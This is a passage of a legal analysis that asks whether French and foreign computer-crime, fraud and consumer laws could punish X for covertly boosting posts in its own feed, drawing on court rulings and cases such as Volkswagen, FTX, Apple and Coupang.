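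The court mentioned only deletions, but it is unlikely to treat other changes more strictly. It described the protected person as somebody with the right to modify data, and that right would mean little if it covered erasing a figure but not correcting it. The court also referred to Articles 323-1 to 323-3 as a group, which includes the distortion offence in Article 323-2. Prosecutors therefore cannot avoid the ruling just by pointing out that Article 323-2 lacks the word "fraudulently". They can argue that distortion was not at issue in the pharmacy case and that French courts are not formally bound by earlier rulings, but a lower court would probably still hesitate to ignore a published decision that mentions the article.

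Concealment alone does not make an owner guilty. In its 2020 ruling, the court described a situation in which there is no offence, but that does not make every other situation an offence. An owner who hides a change may lose the protection of the ruling, but the prosecutor must still prove that the owner distorted the system or acted fraudulently.

### The accountant who corrected his books

Twenty years earlier, the Cour de cassation had upheld the conviction of a man who was authorised to use the system he altered (no. 98-84.752, 8 December 1999). He was the chief accountant of the chamber of commerce in Le Puy-en-Velay. Its accounting software let staff prepare draft entries and locked each entry once somebody validated it. A separate utility called Query could bypass the lock. The accountant admitted using it a few times, at his colleagues' request, to change validated entries that had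 turned out to be wrong.

The case began after an assistant accountant embezzled 800,000 francs and an expert reported that 354 entries were missing from the 1991 list. The chief accountant explained that the software used up a number whenever somebody cancelled a draft, so most of the gaps did not represent missing entries. The software company's technicians confirmed this. The only remaining allegation against him was that he had made a handful of honest corrections without following accounting rules, which required him to leave a wrong entry in place and cancel it out with a new one. The appeal court fined him 10,000 francs and ordered him to pay his employer 30,000 francs in damages.

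He argued that the data offence applied only to third parties, that it required an intention to do harm, and that it was not meant to enforce accounting rules. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that a person is guilty under Article 323-3 if they change or delete data in breach of the regulations in force ("en violation de la réglementation en vigueur"), even if they have access rights and mean no harm.

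This is the most useful precedent for a prosecutor, because it means that permission to use a system does not cover everything a person might do with it. It is less clear how much of it still holds after the 2020 ruling, in which the court cleared the suppliers even though hiding cash sales from the tax authorities is also illegal. The two decisions are compatible if what mattered was whether the records were final. The pharmacists' sales were still provisional because the accounts for the period had not closed, whereas the accountant's entries were final and a rule prohibited anyone from altering them. Ownership may also have mattered. In 2020 the court noted that the pharmacist owned the data. The accountant was altering his employer's books, and the employer had joined the case against him.

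To use the 1999 ruling against X, prosecutors would need a regulation that a covert boost violates. The obvious candidate is Article 27 of the DSA, which requires platforms to set out in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems. It is not a close match, because the accounting rules prohibited the alteration itself, while a platform can comply with Article 27 by disclosing a boost and leaving it in place. If the platform kept the boost secret, the breach would be the failure to disclose it, whereas the data offence concerns what somebody does to data. The duty also did not bind X until late August 2023, six months after the reported boost to Musk's posts.

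### A virus on 65,000 disks

A third ruling, of 12 December 1996 (no. 95-82.198), is weaker authority than commentators sometimes suggest for the view that failing to tell people about a harmful change is itself an offence. A publisher and a software company had ordered 65,000 copies of a promotional disk to go with the computer magazine *Soft et Micro*. While the disk was being prepared in April 1991, the Frodo virus got into the software, and it then infected the computers of many people who bought the magazine.

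A court convicted two computer specialists, but the Paris appeal court acquitted them because it was unsure when the virus had reached the disk. Investigators had never questioned one employee of the copying firm, who might have tested the disk on an infected machine. The Cour de cassation (1996) quashed the acquittal and sent the case back to the appeal court, without finding either man guilty. It objected that the appeal judges had identified gaps in the investigation but acquitted the men without ordering anyone to fill them, and had not answered an argument about the defendants' knowledge of viruses. Nine months later, the appeal court was still considering whether to appoint another expert.

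The summary in the court's official bulletin went further. It said that people commit these offences if they know that a customer's software contains a virus, even one introduced by accident, and do not tell the customer. Françillon pointed out that the ruling itself was less explicit. He also thought it was wrong in principle to treat a failure to inform as an act of interference. In his view, only a positive act can hinder a system under Article 323-2, and the data offence lists only things that people do to data. He approved of a 1997 judgment from Poitiers that acquitted an engineer whose employer had suspended him before he could explain how to open a computer lock he had installed.

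If Françillon is right, a prosecutor cannot base a case on X's failure to tell its users about a boost. The criminal act has to be the boost itself, though X's silence might show that the company knew it was doing something improper.

The disks also differ from a feed in that the virus damaged computers belonging to the magazine's readers, so nobody needed to ask whether the defendants could lawfully distort their own system.

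### The case for convicting an owner

French lawyers have published little about how the distortion offence would apply to X. DDG's *Raid on X’s French Offices and Summons of Elon Musk* (2026), a law firm's note written two days after the February search, suggests that prosecutors are looking for "faulty or negligent use of automated data-processing systems" that helped illegal content to spread. Article 323-2 requires intent, so negligence would not be enough. A feed that spreads illegal posts because people react to them is also working as its engineers built it, even if the result is harmful.

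The wording of the Penal Code gives a better argument that owners can commit these offences. The vandalism provisions just before the computer offences apply only to property "belonging to another", so they do not cover people who damage their own. Article 323-2 contains no such words, and Parliament had removed the nearest equivalent. The Cour de cassation also had an opportunity to say that owners are immune and did not take it. According to the tax authorities' description of the Poitiers decision, the appeal judges had ruled that the system must belong to someone else and that the deletion must happen without the owner's knowledge. The Cour de cassation upheld the result but gave a narrower reason, which included a condition about concealment. That condition would have been pointless if people who control a system could never commit these offences.

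The prosecutor must then explain what it means to distort (*fausser*) a feed. The French verb is broader than the English press suggests. TechCentral.ie's *France launches investigation into X for algorithm manipulation* (2025) translated the first count as organised "disruption", which sounds like a breakdown. But *fausser* can also describe scales that give the wrong weight while appearing to work normally.

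Proving that a system has been made to work wrongly requires a standard for how it should work. The Paris appeal court suggested a source for such a standard in two cases about Minitel chat services, in 1994 and 1997. The defendants had used automatic callers to flood rival services with messages that lured away customers. The court held that they had broken the "rule of the game" for those services, which, as Françillon reports, could come from the law, a contract or the person in charge of the system. If a contract can set the rule, a prosecutor could argue that X's terms of service and its published account of its ranking system bind X as well as its users. On that argument, a company that tells users it ranks posts by their predicted interest would break its own rule if it secretly multiplied one account's scores by 1,000.

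Prosecutors also need a link to France, since any change to X's feed was probably made in the United States. Under Legifrance's *Code pénal* (2022), an offence carried out over an electronic network counts as committed in France if the victim lives there. An author in Lyon who lost readers because X pushed other posts above theirs could be such a victim, but a reader's loss is harder to identify.

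### The case against

X's lawyers can use the same Minitel cases in its defence. The Paris court defined the *maître du système*, the person in charge of a system, as whoever has the power to dispose of it or to decide on its design, organisation or purposes. X has that power over its feed. If X decides that the feed should favour Musk's posts, doing so becomes one of the feed's purposes, and a feed that does so is functioning correctly. The "rule of the game" existed to protect the people who ran these services from outsiders. No court in those cases used it against an operator on behalf of users.

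The structure of the Code also helps X. The computer offences are in the part on crimes against property. A course from UNJF, which teaches law online for French universities, describes them as a recent extension of property protection to intangible property threatened by hacking. An earlier Sénat report discussed the 1988 distortion offence under the heading of sabotage. People do not normally sabotage their own property, although an employee or a co-owner could commit sabotage.

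Article 111-4 of the Code also requires courts to interpret criminal law strictly, and Article 111-3 provides that nobody may be punished for an offence whose elements the law does not define. Judges may apply an old text to new technology, as they have done with these offences since the days of the Minitel, but they may not extend it by analogy because the conduct seems equally bad. Punishing a secret boost because it resembles false scales would be reasoning by analogy. X would add that, on the prosecutor's theory, whether a line of code is criminal depends on what the company's website says about it.

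Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar guarantee. The European Court of Human Rights requires that people be able to foresee from the text of an offence, with the help of court rulings and legal advice if necessary, what would make them guilty. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of illegally selling medicines complained that the definition of a medicine was too vague. The Court rejected his complaint because the courts had given enough guidance and a professional could be expected to take advice. In *Pessino v. France* (2006), a developer kept building after a court suspended his planning permission, and the French courts convicted him of building without permission. The European Court ruled in his favour because no earlier ruling had treated the two offences as the same, so even a professional with good lawyers could not have foreseen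 the conviction.

X also has good lawyers, and its position falls between these cases. There appears to be no reported Cour de cassation decision in which an owner was convicted of distorting its own system, so X's position resembles the developer's. But the court warned in 2020 that the protection it gives owners covers people who do not hide what they do, and a careful lawyer would have noticed that condition. The warning came too late for conduct before January 2020, but Musk did not own the company then.

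The case against liability is stronger when the company has merely kept a boost secret. To convict, a court would have to choose the broad reading of "other users", treat the company's own decision as a distortion, and defend both steps as foreseeable. Prosecutors have a better chance if they can show that the company knowingly broke a definite rule or promise about the feed.

### Whose data did anyone extract?

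Ownership raises a separate problem for the extraction count. Parliament added extraction to the data offence in 2014, largely because theft law had dealt badly with copied information. French courts had been reluctant to treat data as something that can be stolen. Extraction is the computer-crime counterpart of theft, so it normally requires that the data came from someone else.

If X copied posts, messages or browsing records from its own servers, it took them from a system it controls and is entitled to enter. The 2020 ruling concerned deletion, but its reasoning would also help X against a charge of copying. A prosecutor would have to show that users' rights over their personal data limit what the company may do inside its own system, and that X knew it was exceeding those limits. The 1999 ruling supports the first point, because data-protection law is a body of regulations in force that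 restricts what companies do with data and, unlike Article 27 of the DSA, can prohibit the act itself.

Another possibility is that the case concerns X's sharing of data with xAI. In 2024 X used European users' public posts to train Grok by default, until the Irish data-protection authority took it to court and X agreed to stop. X and xAI were then separate companies, but X had agreed to hand over the posts, so xAI had the system owner's permission. If any permission was missing, it was the users'. Paris prosecutors have not said publicly whether this episode is part of the case.

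The count would be much easier to prove if the data had come from users' own devices. An app that copied a phone's address book without permission would extract data from someone else's system. Prosecutors have not alleged this in anything they have published.

In May, the Parquet de Paris (2026) added a separate count of unlawfully collecting personal data, which fits data about X's users better than extraction does. That offence protects the people whom the data describe, regardless of who owns the computer. If both counts rest on the same facts, the judges could keep the personal-data count and drop extraction.

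### Five changes, from an announcement to an update

An announced change is the easiest case, because the 2020 ruling protects a rights-holder who acts openly. X hid nothing when Musk announced its October 2026 changes, so users who dislike the new feed have no complaint under the tampering offences. An announcement would not excuse a change that the law prohibits outright, as the accountant's case shows.

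Suppose instead that the company deliberately boosts one account without telling the public, and has never said anything about how it treats individual accounts. On the narrow reading of "other users", the company may have hidden nothing from the relevant users, because engineers who can open the code can see the multiplier. A conviction is unlikely, since a prosecutor would have to persuade the court that the readers are the relevant users, and would still lack a clear standard that the boost had distorted, because ranking systems routinely use multipliers.

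A prosecution has better prospects if the same boost contradicts what the company has told the public, for instance that it ranks every account by the same rules. The company would then have secretly departed from a standard it set itself. X would object that a false statement on a website does not change how a server works. The prosecutor could reply with the accountant's case, where a rule outside the computer also determined whether a change was criminal. The same correction was lawful while an entry was in draft and criminal once somebody had validated it. The weak point in the comparison is that accounting rules are law and a company's promise is not. The DSA narrows that gap for changes made since August 2023, because it requires a platform to describe its main ranking parameters in its terms. A court could reasonably let this case go to trial, but a conviction would be unprecedented,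 and X would have a serious argument under Article 7.

An employee's unauthorised edit is a much more familiar case. A system prompt is data in a computer system, so an employee who adds a line without permission introduces data without the right to do so. Good motives are no defence, as the accountant's case shows. In a 1994 ruling that Françillon discusses, the head of a company's computer department had supplied wrong VAT codes for its products shortly before she left. The Cour de cassation held that deliberately entering inaccurate data necessarily showed a guilty state of mind. If xAI's account of May 2025 is right and somebody evaded its review process to change Grok's prompt, the edit would fit the data offence well, leaving aside whether French courts could hear the case. Whether the February 2025 edit fits is less certain. If the employee had authority to submit changes and reviewers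 let this one through, the company may have permitted it by mistake, and the employee may not have known that permission was lacking.

Ownership is no obstacle to applying the offences when an update alters users' own devices. A company that secretly slows a user's phone or disables one of its functions interferes with another person's system, as the virus did. A company can also commit the offence without sending anything to the other system. In the 1996 Minitel case about prize games, the manager of one service had built a points counter into his software that refreshed players' screens every 35 seconds. The telephone company France Télécom's system automatically cut off callers after five minutes without any data transfer, and the refreshing prevented this. The court convicted the manager of hindering an automated data-processing system, although he had changed only his own program.

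The company's main defence would be consent, since users normally agree to updates when they install an app. That consent is unlikely to cover an effect the company concealed. French authorities have nevertheless preferred to use other laws against this kind of conduct. In 2020 Apple paid €25 million to settle a French case over iPhone updates that could slow down older phones. The authorities treated its failure to warn customers as a misleading commercial practice.

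A covert change to X's feed would not normally fall into this last group, because the change takes place on X's servers. The phone still works properly when it displays the posts in the order it receives them, even if the list is not what the phone's owner was led to expect.

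## How do other countries' computer-crime laws treat the owner?

Most computer-crime laws outside France punish tampering only if the person lacked permission from whoever controls the computer. A company that changes its own feed can give itself that permission. A case against the company is slightly easier to make under German and South Korean law, because some offences there protect people who depend on a system someone else runs. A company is in a much weaker position if it sends harmful code to its users' phones or computers.

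### "Without right" in the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened the Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in November 2001. France, Germany, the UK and the US have joined it. Article 4 requires them to criminalise "the damaging, deletion, deterioration, alteration or suppression of computer data without right". Article 5 does the same for "the serious hindering without right of the functioning of a computer system" by means of data.

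The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) says that "without right" can mean without authority, and that authority may come from a law, a contract or somebody's consent. It also says that "legitimate and common operating or commercial practices" should not be criminalised. One example is an operator installing new software that disables similar programs already on the system, which the report considers lawful even if it seriously hinders the system.

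X could put routine changes to its ranking weights in the same category. A prosecutor could reply that a secret boost is not "legitimate" if it contradicts what the company has told the public. The report partly supports this argument, because it describes Article 5 as protecting the interest of users, as well as operators, in systems that function properly. But its examples of serious hindering are viruses, floods of email and denial-of-service attacks. These all slow a system down or stop it from working, whereas a feed that favours one account still loads normally.

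The explanatory report's interpretation of the treaty is not binding, and a country can criminalise more than the treaty requires, including conduct by owners.

### The last words of the EU definition

*Directive 2013/40/EU* requires every EU country except Denmark to have similar offences. The system offence in Article 4 and the data offence in Article 5 apply only to acts committed "intentionally and without right". The definition of "without right", which the European Parliament and the Council added to the Commission's proposal, covers conduct that the owner, or somebody else with rights in all or part of the system, has not authorised, as well as conduct "not permitted under national law".

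A prosecutor could use the last five words against an owner. Suppose that a platform authorises a secret boost but breaks another law by doing so. The owner has given permission, yet national law has not, so on a literal reading the platform acts without right. The other law might be a data-protection rule, or the DSA's duty to state the main ranking parameters. (The DSA is an EU regulation, but it applies directly in each member state, so a court could reasonably treat it as part of national law.)

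Read literally, the definition would also apply to the police. An officer who searches a suspect's computer under a warrant has the law's permission but not the owner's, and so would be acting without right. The definition makes better sense if either permission is enough. An owner would then always have a defence, because it has its own authorisation, and the definition's last words would protect only people such as the officer.

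Even if courts accepted the literal reading, a law that bans the change itself would be a better basis for prosecution than the DSA's disclosure duty. Under the directive's preamble, breaking a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for prosecuting someone for unauthorised access. This concerns users and employees who break an owner's rules, but X could argue that the same caution should apply to an owner that breaks its own rules.

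The directive also cannot make anyone criminally liable by itself, as the EU's Court of Justice has held about directives in general. Prosecutors need a national offence, and the directive is mainly a guide to interpreting it.

### The person responsible for the computer: the UK

British law comes closest to an express exemption for owners. Section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to do an "unauthorised act in relation to a computer", knowing that it is unauthorised. The person must also intend to impair the operation of a computer or program, hinder access to data or make data less reliable, or be reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years.

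Under section 17(8) of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, an act is not "unauthorised" if the person doing it has "responsibility for the computer" and is "entitled to determine whether the act may ...", or has consent from such a person. X is responsible for its servers and decides what happens on them, and its engineers act with its consent.

Without that definition, section 3 might cover some covert manipulation. In a 2002 case about two men accused of hacking the financial-data company Bloomberg, the High Court held that making a computer record a false sender impairs the reliability of its data. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, still relies on the case. By the same reasoning, false view counts could impair the reliability of a platform's data. Because of the definition, a prosecutor would also have to argue that no company is "entitled to determine"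 that it may do something unlawful. But the phrase seems to refer to control of the computer, and no reported case appears to have adopted the wider reading.

Employees have less protection than their employer. In *Allison*, a case about access to customers' accounts, the House of Lords ruled that an employee commits an offence by knowingly going beyond limits that the employer has clearly defined. If xAI had a clear rule that reviewers must approve changes to Grok's system prompt, an employee who evaded it could commit an offence under the Act. The case would also need a link to the UK. For section 3, this normally means that the person or the computer was in the country, so the offence would usually not cover a change that an engineer in the United States makes to an American server. French law can apply if the victim lives in France.

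### Damage "without authorization": the United States

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its tampering offence applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and by doing so "intentionally causes damage without authorization, to a protected computer". Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Damage means "impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information.

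The statute does not specify whose authorization counts. In practice, authorization depends on whether the person who controls the computer agreed to the damage, and X is that person when it changes its own servers.

The Supreme Court's best-known ruling on the CFAA concerned a different offence, obtaining information by exceeding authorized access. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for work. The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three on 3 June 2021. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from areas of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren had access to the database, so his improper reason for searching it did not make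 the search an offence of this kind.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett described the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a footnote suggests that the gate might be a form of authentication, such as a password. The Court did not settle whether a contract or policy can also limit access.

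*Van Buren* does not decide what damage without authorization means, but its reasoning helps an owner. The Court was reluctant to make every breach of a workplace policy or website's terms a crime. It also said that the statute's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harm, such as corrupted files. A multiplier that moves one person's posts up the feed does not corrupt anything. It may give users a misleading selection of posts, but that is closer to deception than to technological harm.

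### When the company's code runs on a user's phone

American plaintiffs have had more success arguing that a company needs permission to change other people's devices. In January 2017 Apple released an iPhone update, iOS 10.2.1, and told users in an alert that it would fix bugs and improve security. The update also limited the performance of some older phones to prevent them from shutting down when a worn battery could not supply enough power. The users who sued said it cut processing speed by as much as half. Apple did not fully explain the feature until December 2017, after independent tests had revealed the slowdown.

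The users in *In re Apple Inc. Device Performance Litigation* said that Apple had damaged their phones in breach of the CFAA. They had agreed to install an update, but not one that would slow the phone. MTLR's *Stretched Beyond the Breaking Point* (2019), a comment in a University of Michigan law journal, criticised the lawsuit as an attempt to stretch a broad and vague hacking law to new circumstances. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Suit Against Apple Over Device Performance Throttling* (2018) reported that a judge had found some of the computer-fraud claims insufficient. Other computer-intrusion claims survived, including some about what Apple had failed to disclose. The case ended in a class settlement of up to $500 million in which Apple admitted no wrongdoing. No court decided at trial whether the slowdown was unauthorized damage.

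A later lawsuit led to a clearer ruling on permission. Owners of the iPhone 7 complained that iOS 15, released in 2021, had made their phones slow and unreliable. Apple replied that the owners had installed the update voluntarily. Judge P. Casey Pitts rejected that defence in August 2024 (FindLaw, *Margolis v. Apple Inc*). He wrote that installing the software did not authorise Apple to damage the phones unless Apple had adequately disclosed the risks. Otherwise, he reasoned, nobody who downloaded a program with hidden spyware could bring a claim.

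The federal claim failed anyway, for two other reasons. The judge held that "intentionally" in the CFAA means a conscious desire to cause damage. Knowing that iOS 15 might slow older phones was not enough, since Apple might have thought that the benefits outweighed the loss of speed. The plaintiffs had also failed to show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year, which the CFAA requires for a civil claim of this kind. This second problem was much easier to fix, because the judge agreed that they could add up losses across all affected users. A million people losing half a cent each would be enough. Prosecutors could rely on the number of computers instead of the loss, because damage to ten or more within a year also makes the offence a felony.

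Bloomberg Law's *Apple Gets Claims Trimmed in Suit Over iPhone 7 Performance* (2025) reported that the plaintiffs tried again, but the judge cut the federal computer claim on 3 April 2025, this time without permission to refile it. The plaintiffs had argued that Apple slowed old phones to sell new ones and had slowed phones on purpose before. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no facts to support the alleged sales motive. It also thought the earlier slowdown undermined the theory, because stopping old phones from shutting down gives their owners less reason to replace them.

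A claim under California's computer-crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, did survive the 2024 ruling. The statute requires a person to act "knowingly and without permission", and the judge thought the plaintiffs had adequately alleged knowledge. The difference between knowledge and purpose matters for covert changes because a company will often know that a change harms some users without aiming to harm them.

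The British offence might also be easier to use than the federal American one in such a case, because it requires only recklessness about impairing a computer, as long as the person knows that the act is unauthorised. British courts also recognise that consent has limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to his former employer. The High Court held that a company does not consent to messages sent to disrupt its system just because it accepts email.

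None of this applies easily to a feed, because X changes its ranking on its own servers. The argument would be stronger if the company installed the recommender system or AI model on the user's phone and then covertly changed it, since the user controls the phone and the company would need their permission.

### Who depends on the system: Germany

Under section 303a of the German Criminal Code, anyone who unlawfully (*rechtswidrig*) deletes, suppresses or changes data, or makes it unusable, faces up to two years in prison. The section does not explicitly require that the data belong to another person, so read literally it could cover people who edit their own files. German courts and most commentators therefore require that somebody else had the right to decide what happens to the data.

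Under German law, the right to change data usually belongs to whoever stored it. In 2013 an appeal court in Nuremberg applied this rule even to data that an employee had stored on a work laptop. The rule would normally give a social network such as X the right to change its own ranking weights, but users might have rights over posts they wrote and uploaded. A platform that secretly rewrote a user's post would therefore run a greater risk of criminal liability than one that moved the post down the feed. Hiding the post from strangers would be hard to treat as suppression if the author could still open it.

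Section 303b, on computer sabotage, is more promising for a prosecutor. It protects data processing that is "für einen anderen von wesentlicher Bedeutung", of substantial importance to another person. The offender must disrupt that processing considerably in one of three ways:

- committing the data offence in section 303a
- entering or transmitting data with the intention of causing someone a disadvantage
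- destroying, damaging, removing or altering the equipment or a data carrier

The maximum sentence is three years, or five if the processing is of substantial importance to somebody else's business or to a public authority.

The section can apply even when the defendant owns the machine. A hosting company that wrecked its own server to ruin a customer could be guilty, because the customer depended on the server. By analogy, a prosecutor might charge a platform that entered a hidden penalty to destroy a shop that relied on its feed for sales.

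Even then, the platform could argue that its software was not disrupted and ranked the shop lower as instructed. The prosecutor would also have to prove intent to cause a disadvantage, and a company that boosts its owner's posts may only want to help the owner. Ordinary readers would have a weaker case than the shop. When lawmakers extended the offence to private individuals in 2007, they explained that the processing must be central to the person's life, for instance to their work, and that everyday private communication would not normally qualify. There appears to be no reported conviction of a platform for changing its own ranking.

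### Obstructing another person's business: South Korea

Article 314(2) of South Korea's Criminal Act makes it a crime to obstruct another's business by damaging a computer or its records, entering "false information or improper commands", or disrupting data processing in some other way. The article does not mention permission. The maximum penalty is five years in prison or a fine of 15 million won.

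The South Korean Supreme Court has defined an improper command as one that departs from the purpose for which the system is run. The data processing must also go wrong, which includes performing a function other than the intended one. In a 2009 case, defendants sent fake clicks to the servers that a web portal used to rank search results. The court held that the offence was complete once the false clicks entered the portal's statistics, even if no ranking changed.

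Prosecutors later used the article in a major political case. Kim Dong-won, a blogger known as Druking, used software to add tens of millions of reactions to comments under online news stories, so that the comments he favoured would rank higher. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld a three-year prison sentence that covered this offence. In 2021 it upheld a two-year sentence for Kim Kyoung-soo, a provincial governor and ally of President Moon Jae-in, for conspiring with him.

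These convictions show that a court can treat distorting a ranking as a computer crime even if nobody broke into the system and the software kept running. But the victims were the portals, whose rankings outsiders had corrupted. An owner that rigs its own ranking does not obstruct its own business, so the prosecutor would need another victim, such as a seller who lost customers. The prosecutor would also have to show that the change departed from the system's purpose. The owner normally sets that purpose, although its public promises might be evidence of it. When South Korean prosecutors charged the retailer Coupang over its product rankings, they relied on competition law instead.

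### Where a case against an owner is possible

The table shows how each law's wording would apply to a covert change that the company's leaders approved. Few courts have considered the question, so most entries are predictions.

| Law | Whose permission or interest counts | Company's own feed | Harmful update to users' devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | Whoever has authority over the system | Unlikely | Possible |
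| EU directive | The owner or another right holder; perhaps also national law | Unlikely, unless the change breaks another law | Possible |
| UK, section 3 | The person responsible for the computer | Almost excluded | Possible; recklessness is enough |
| US, CFAA | Whoever can authorise the damage | Almost excluded | Possible; requires a purpose to damage |
| Germany, sections 303a and 303b | Whoever has rights over the data or depends on the processing | Possible if the aim is to harm a dependent business | Possible |
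| South Korea, Article 314(2) | The person whose business suffers | Possible on the wording, but untested | Possible if it obstructs a business |
| France, Article 323-2 | Not stated | Open | Possible |

France's wording is unusually open because the text of Article 323-2 does not require the act to be without right, the disruption to be serious, or another person to own or depend on the system. It covers distorting a system as well as hindering it. *Les infractions portant atteinte à la sécurité du système informatique d'une entreprise* (Maalaoui, 2011), a Montreal thesis comparing French and Canadian law, cites a 1998 appeal judgment from Nîmes in which the judges found that a system is altered when it produces a result different from the one it should have produced. A secretly boosted feed could meet that test even while running smoothly, provided that a court can say what the feed should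 have shown.

Judges have therefore mainly set the limits on the French offence, including in the 2020 ruling on people entitled to alter data. X can argue that French courts should read "without right" into Article 323-2, to match the Budapest Convention and the EU directive. Prosecutors can answer that both texts set minimum standards and leave France free to punish more conduct.

The United States generally extradites people to France only for conduct that is a serious offence in both countries. If covertly changing one's own feed is not a crime under American law, French prosecutors would struggle to have Musk extradited on the manipulation count, even if French judges decided that Article 323-2 covers it.

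## Can fraud, consumer or market offences reach a covert change instead?

These offences can reach a covert change if somebody handed over money because of what a company said, or failed to say, about its system. Fraud and consumer offences punish the deception, so it does not matter who owns the software. They are harder to apply to a free political feed, whose readers lose no money and may never have received a specific false statement. The closest test so far is in South Korea, where prosecutors have charged the retailer Coupang over the order of its search results.

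### Volkswagen, FTX and Apple

Volkswagen wrote the software for its own diesel engines, and no prosecutor accused it of hacking them. The software used signs such as speed, steering and journey length to detect when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. It ran the pollution controls in full during the test but weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen thereby deceived the American regulators who certified the cars and the customers who bought them as "clean diesel".

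In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in a federal court in Detroit to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. The conspiracy count covered defrauding the United States, wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) and breaking the Clean Air Act. The company paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Its agreed statement of facts proved intent. Supervisors had realised that they could not build a diesel engine that met the US emissions limits and would still sell, so engineers designed software to cheat the test. Employees later deleted thousands of documents. The software itself was strong evidence of intent, because it is hard to think of an honest reason to run pollution controls properly only during a test.

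German prosecutors charged individuals, and on 26 May 2025 the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud after a trial of almost four years. It sent two to prison, one for four and a half years, and gave the others suspended sentences. The defendants could still appeal. Fraud in German law requires a financial loss, and here the buyers had paid for cars that the authorities could have barred from the road.

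France has an offence of deception (*tromperie*), which covers misleading the other party to a contract about the essential qualities of goods or services. The penalty rises if the deception endangers human health. In 2021 investigating judges in Paris placed Volkswagen, Renault, Peugeot and Citroën under formal investigation for this aggravated form. The companies denied the allegations. In 2025 the prosecutor asked for Volkswagen to stand trial, but no French conviction has been reported. X's users arguably have a contract with it too, since they accept its terms of service, but no court appears to have applied the offence to a feed.

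The software of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX is a closer technical match for a feed, because it ran on the company's own servers. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled the trading firm Alameda Research. In July 2019 FTX's engineers added an "allow_negative" setting to the exchange's code, which let Alameda's balance fall below zero. Alameda also received an exemption from the automatic sale of a losing customer's assets and, eventually, a $65 billion credit line. Like the multiplier that Twitter reportedly gave Musk, these privileges favoured one account and were invisible to other users.

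On 31 July 2019 Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's". Prosecutors showed the jury that FTX had changed its code in Alameda's favour that same day. Gary Wang, an FTX co-founder who had pleaded guilty, testified that Bankman-Fried had told him to make the change. In November 2023 the jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts, including wire fraud against FTX's customers and Alameda's lenders. The judge found that customers had lost $8 billion and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Bankman-Fried appealed.

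The crime was taking customers' money while lying about how FTX would treat it. Alameda's privilege was not itself a crime, since an exchange can openly lend to a related company. If Alameda had never used the privilege, the tweet would still have been false, but prosecutors would have found it much harder to identify a victim of fraud.

Apple's €25 million French settlement over slowed iPhones shows that failing to tell customers something can be a misleading commercial practice. A group that campaigns against planned obsolescence complained in December 2017, and the Paris prosecutor passed the matter to the consumer-protection authority. The authority found that Apple had not warned owners of the iPhone 6, SE and 7 that two updates, iOS 10.2.1 and 11.2, could slow their phones. Owners could not go back to the earlier software, and many may have had to buy a new battery or phone.

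Apple also agreed to publish a notice on its website for a month. The case ended in a settlement, which the prosecutor approved, so no court examined Apple's intent. The authority did not accuse Apple of planned obsolescence. The case also involved a physical product that people had paid for.

### How Coupang ranked its own products

Coupang is South Korea's largest online retailer. It sells products that it buys from suppliers, own-brand products from its subsidiary CPLB, and products from independent sellers, who pay it a commission. It shows shoppers its standard search order, called Coupang Ranking, with a description that lists sales, user preferences and the quality of the product information among the factors considered.

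The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), the country's competition regulator, concluded that Coupang had secretly moved its own products up this ranking. The Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission's Correction Order for Coupang 'Countdown'* describes three techniques. One fixed Coupang's products in the first three positions. Another multiplied by 1.5 the basic search scores of own-brand products and of the fashion products Coupang bought in. A third, the "Cold Start Framework", also gave Coupang's products fixed positions.

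Even a multiplier of 1.5 would have been just enough to lift the imaginary post in the earlier example above its rival. Fixing an item's position has a larger effect because its score no longer matters. Some of Coupang's own brands went from outside the top 100 to first place, according to a Korean press report in the files of the US Trade Representative (USTR). According to the same report, the KFTC found that the manipulation was systematic and company-wide, which is relevant to intent because it makes an isolated engineering error unlikely.

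On 13 June 2024 the KFTC announced a fine of 140 billion won. It also accused Coupang of getting employees to write favourable reviews of its own brands. The Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Seoul newspaper, reported that the fine was the largest ever imposed on a retailer and that the KFTC had decided to refer the companies to prosecutors. Prosecutors need such a referral before they can bring charges under South Korea's competition law. The fine rose to 162.8 billion won, about $120 million, when the KFTC added 11 more months of sales to its calculation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Delivers Decision Document to Coupang*.

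The legal ground was the unfair inducement of customers by deceit. The KFTC said shoppers had come to believe Coupang's products were better than other sellers' and bought them as a result. Coupang replied that the decision could force it to abandon a plan for free nationwide delivery and 22 trillion won of investment in the goods it buys directly (Daum's *Coupang hit with $102 million fine from FTC over search results manipulation*). This argument does not address whether it deceived customers.

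Coupang's better defence, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *'Coupang' involved in 'Ranking Manipulation' faces first trial on 24th*, is that all retailers promote their own brands. A supermarket that puts its own coffee at eye level deceives nobody, because shoppers know who arranges the shelves. But supermarkets do not normally tell shoppers that products are shelved in order of sales and customer preference. If the description of Coupang Ranking led shoppers to expect such an order, fixing Coupang's own bottled water in first place could mislead them.

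### The indictment of May 2025

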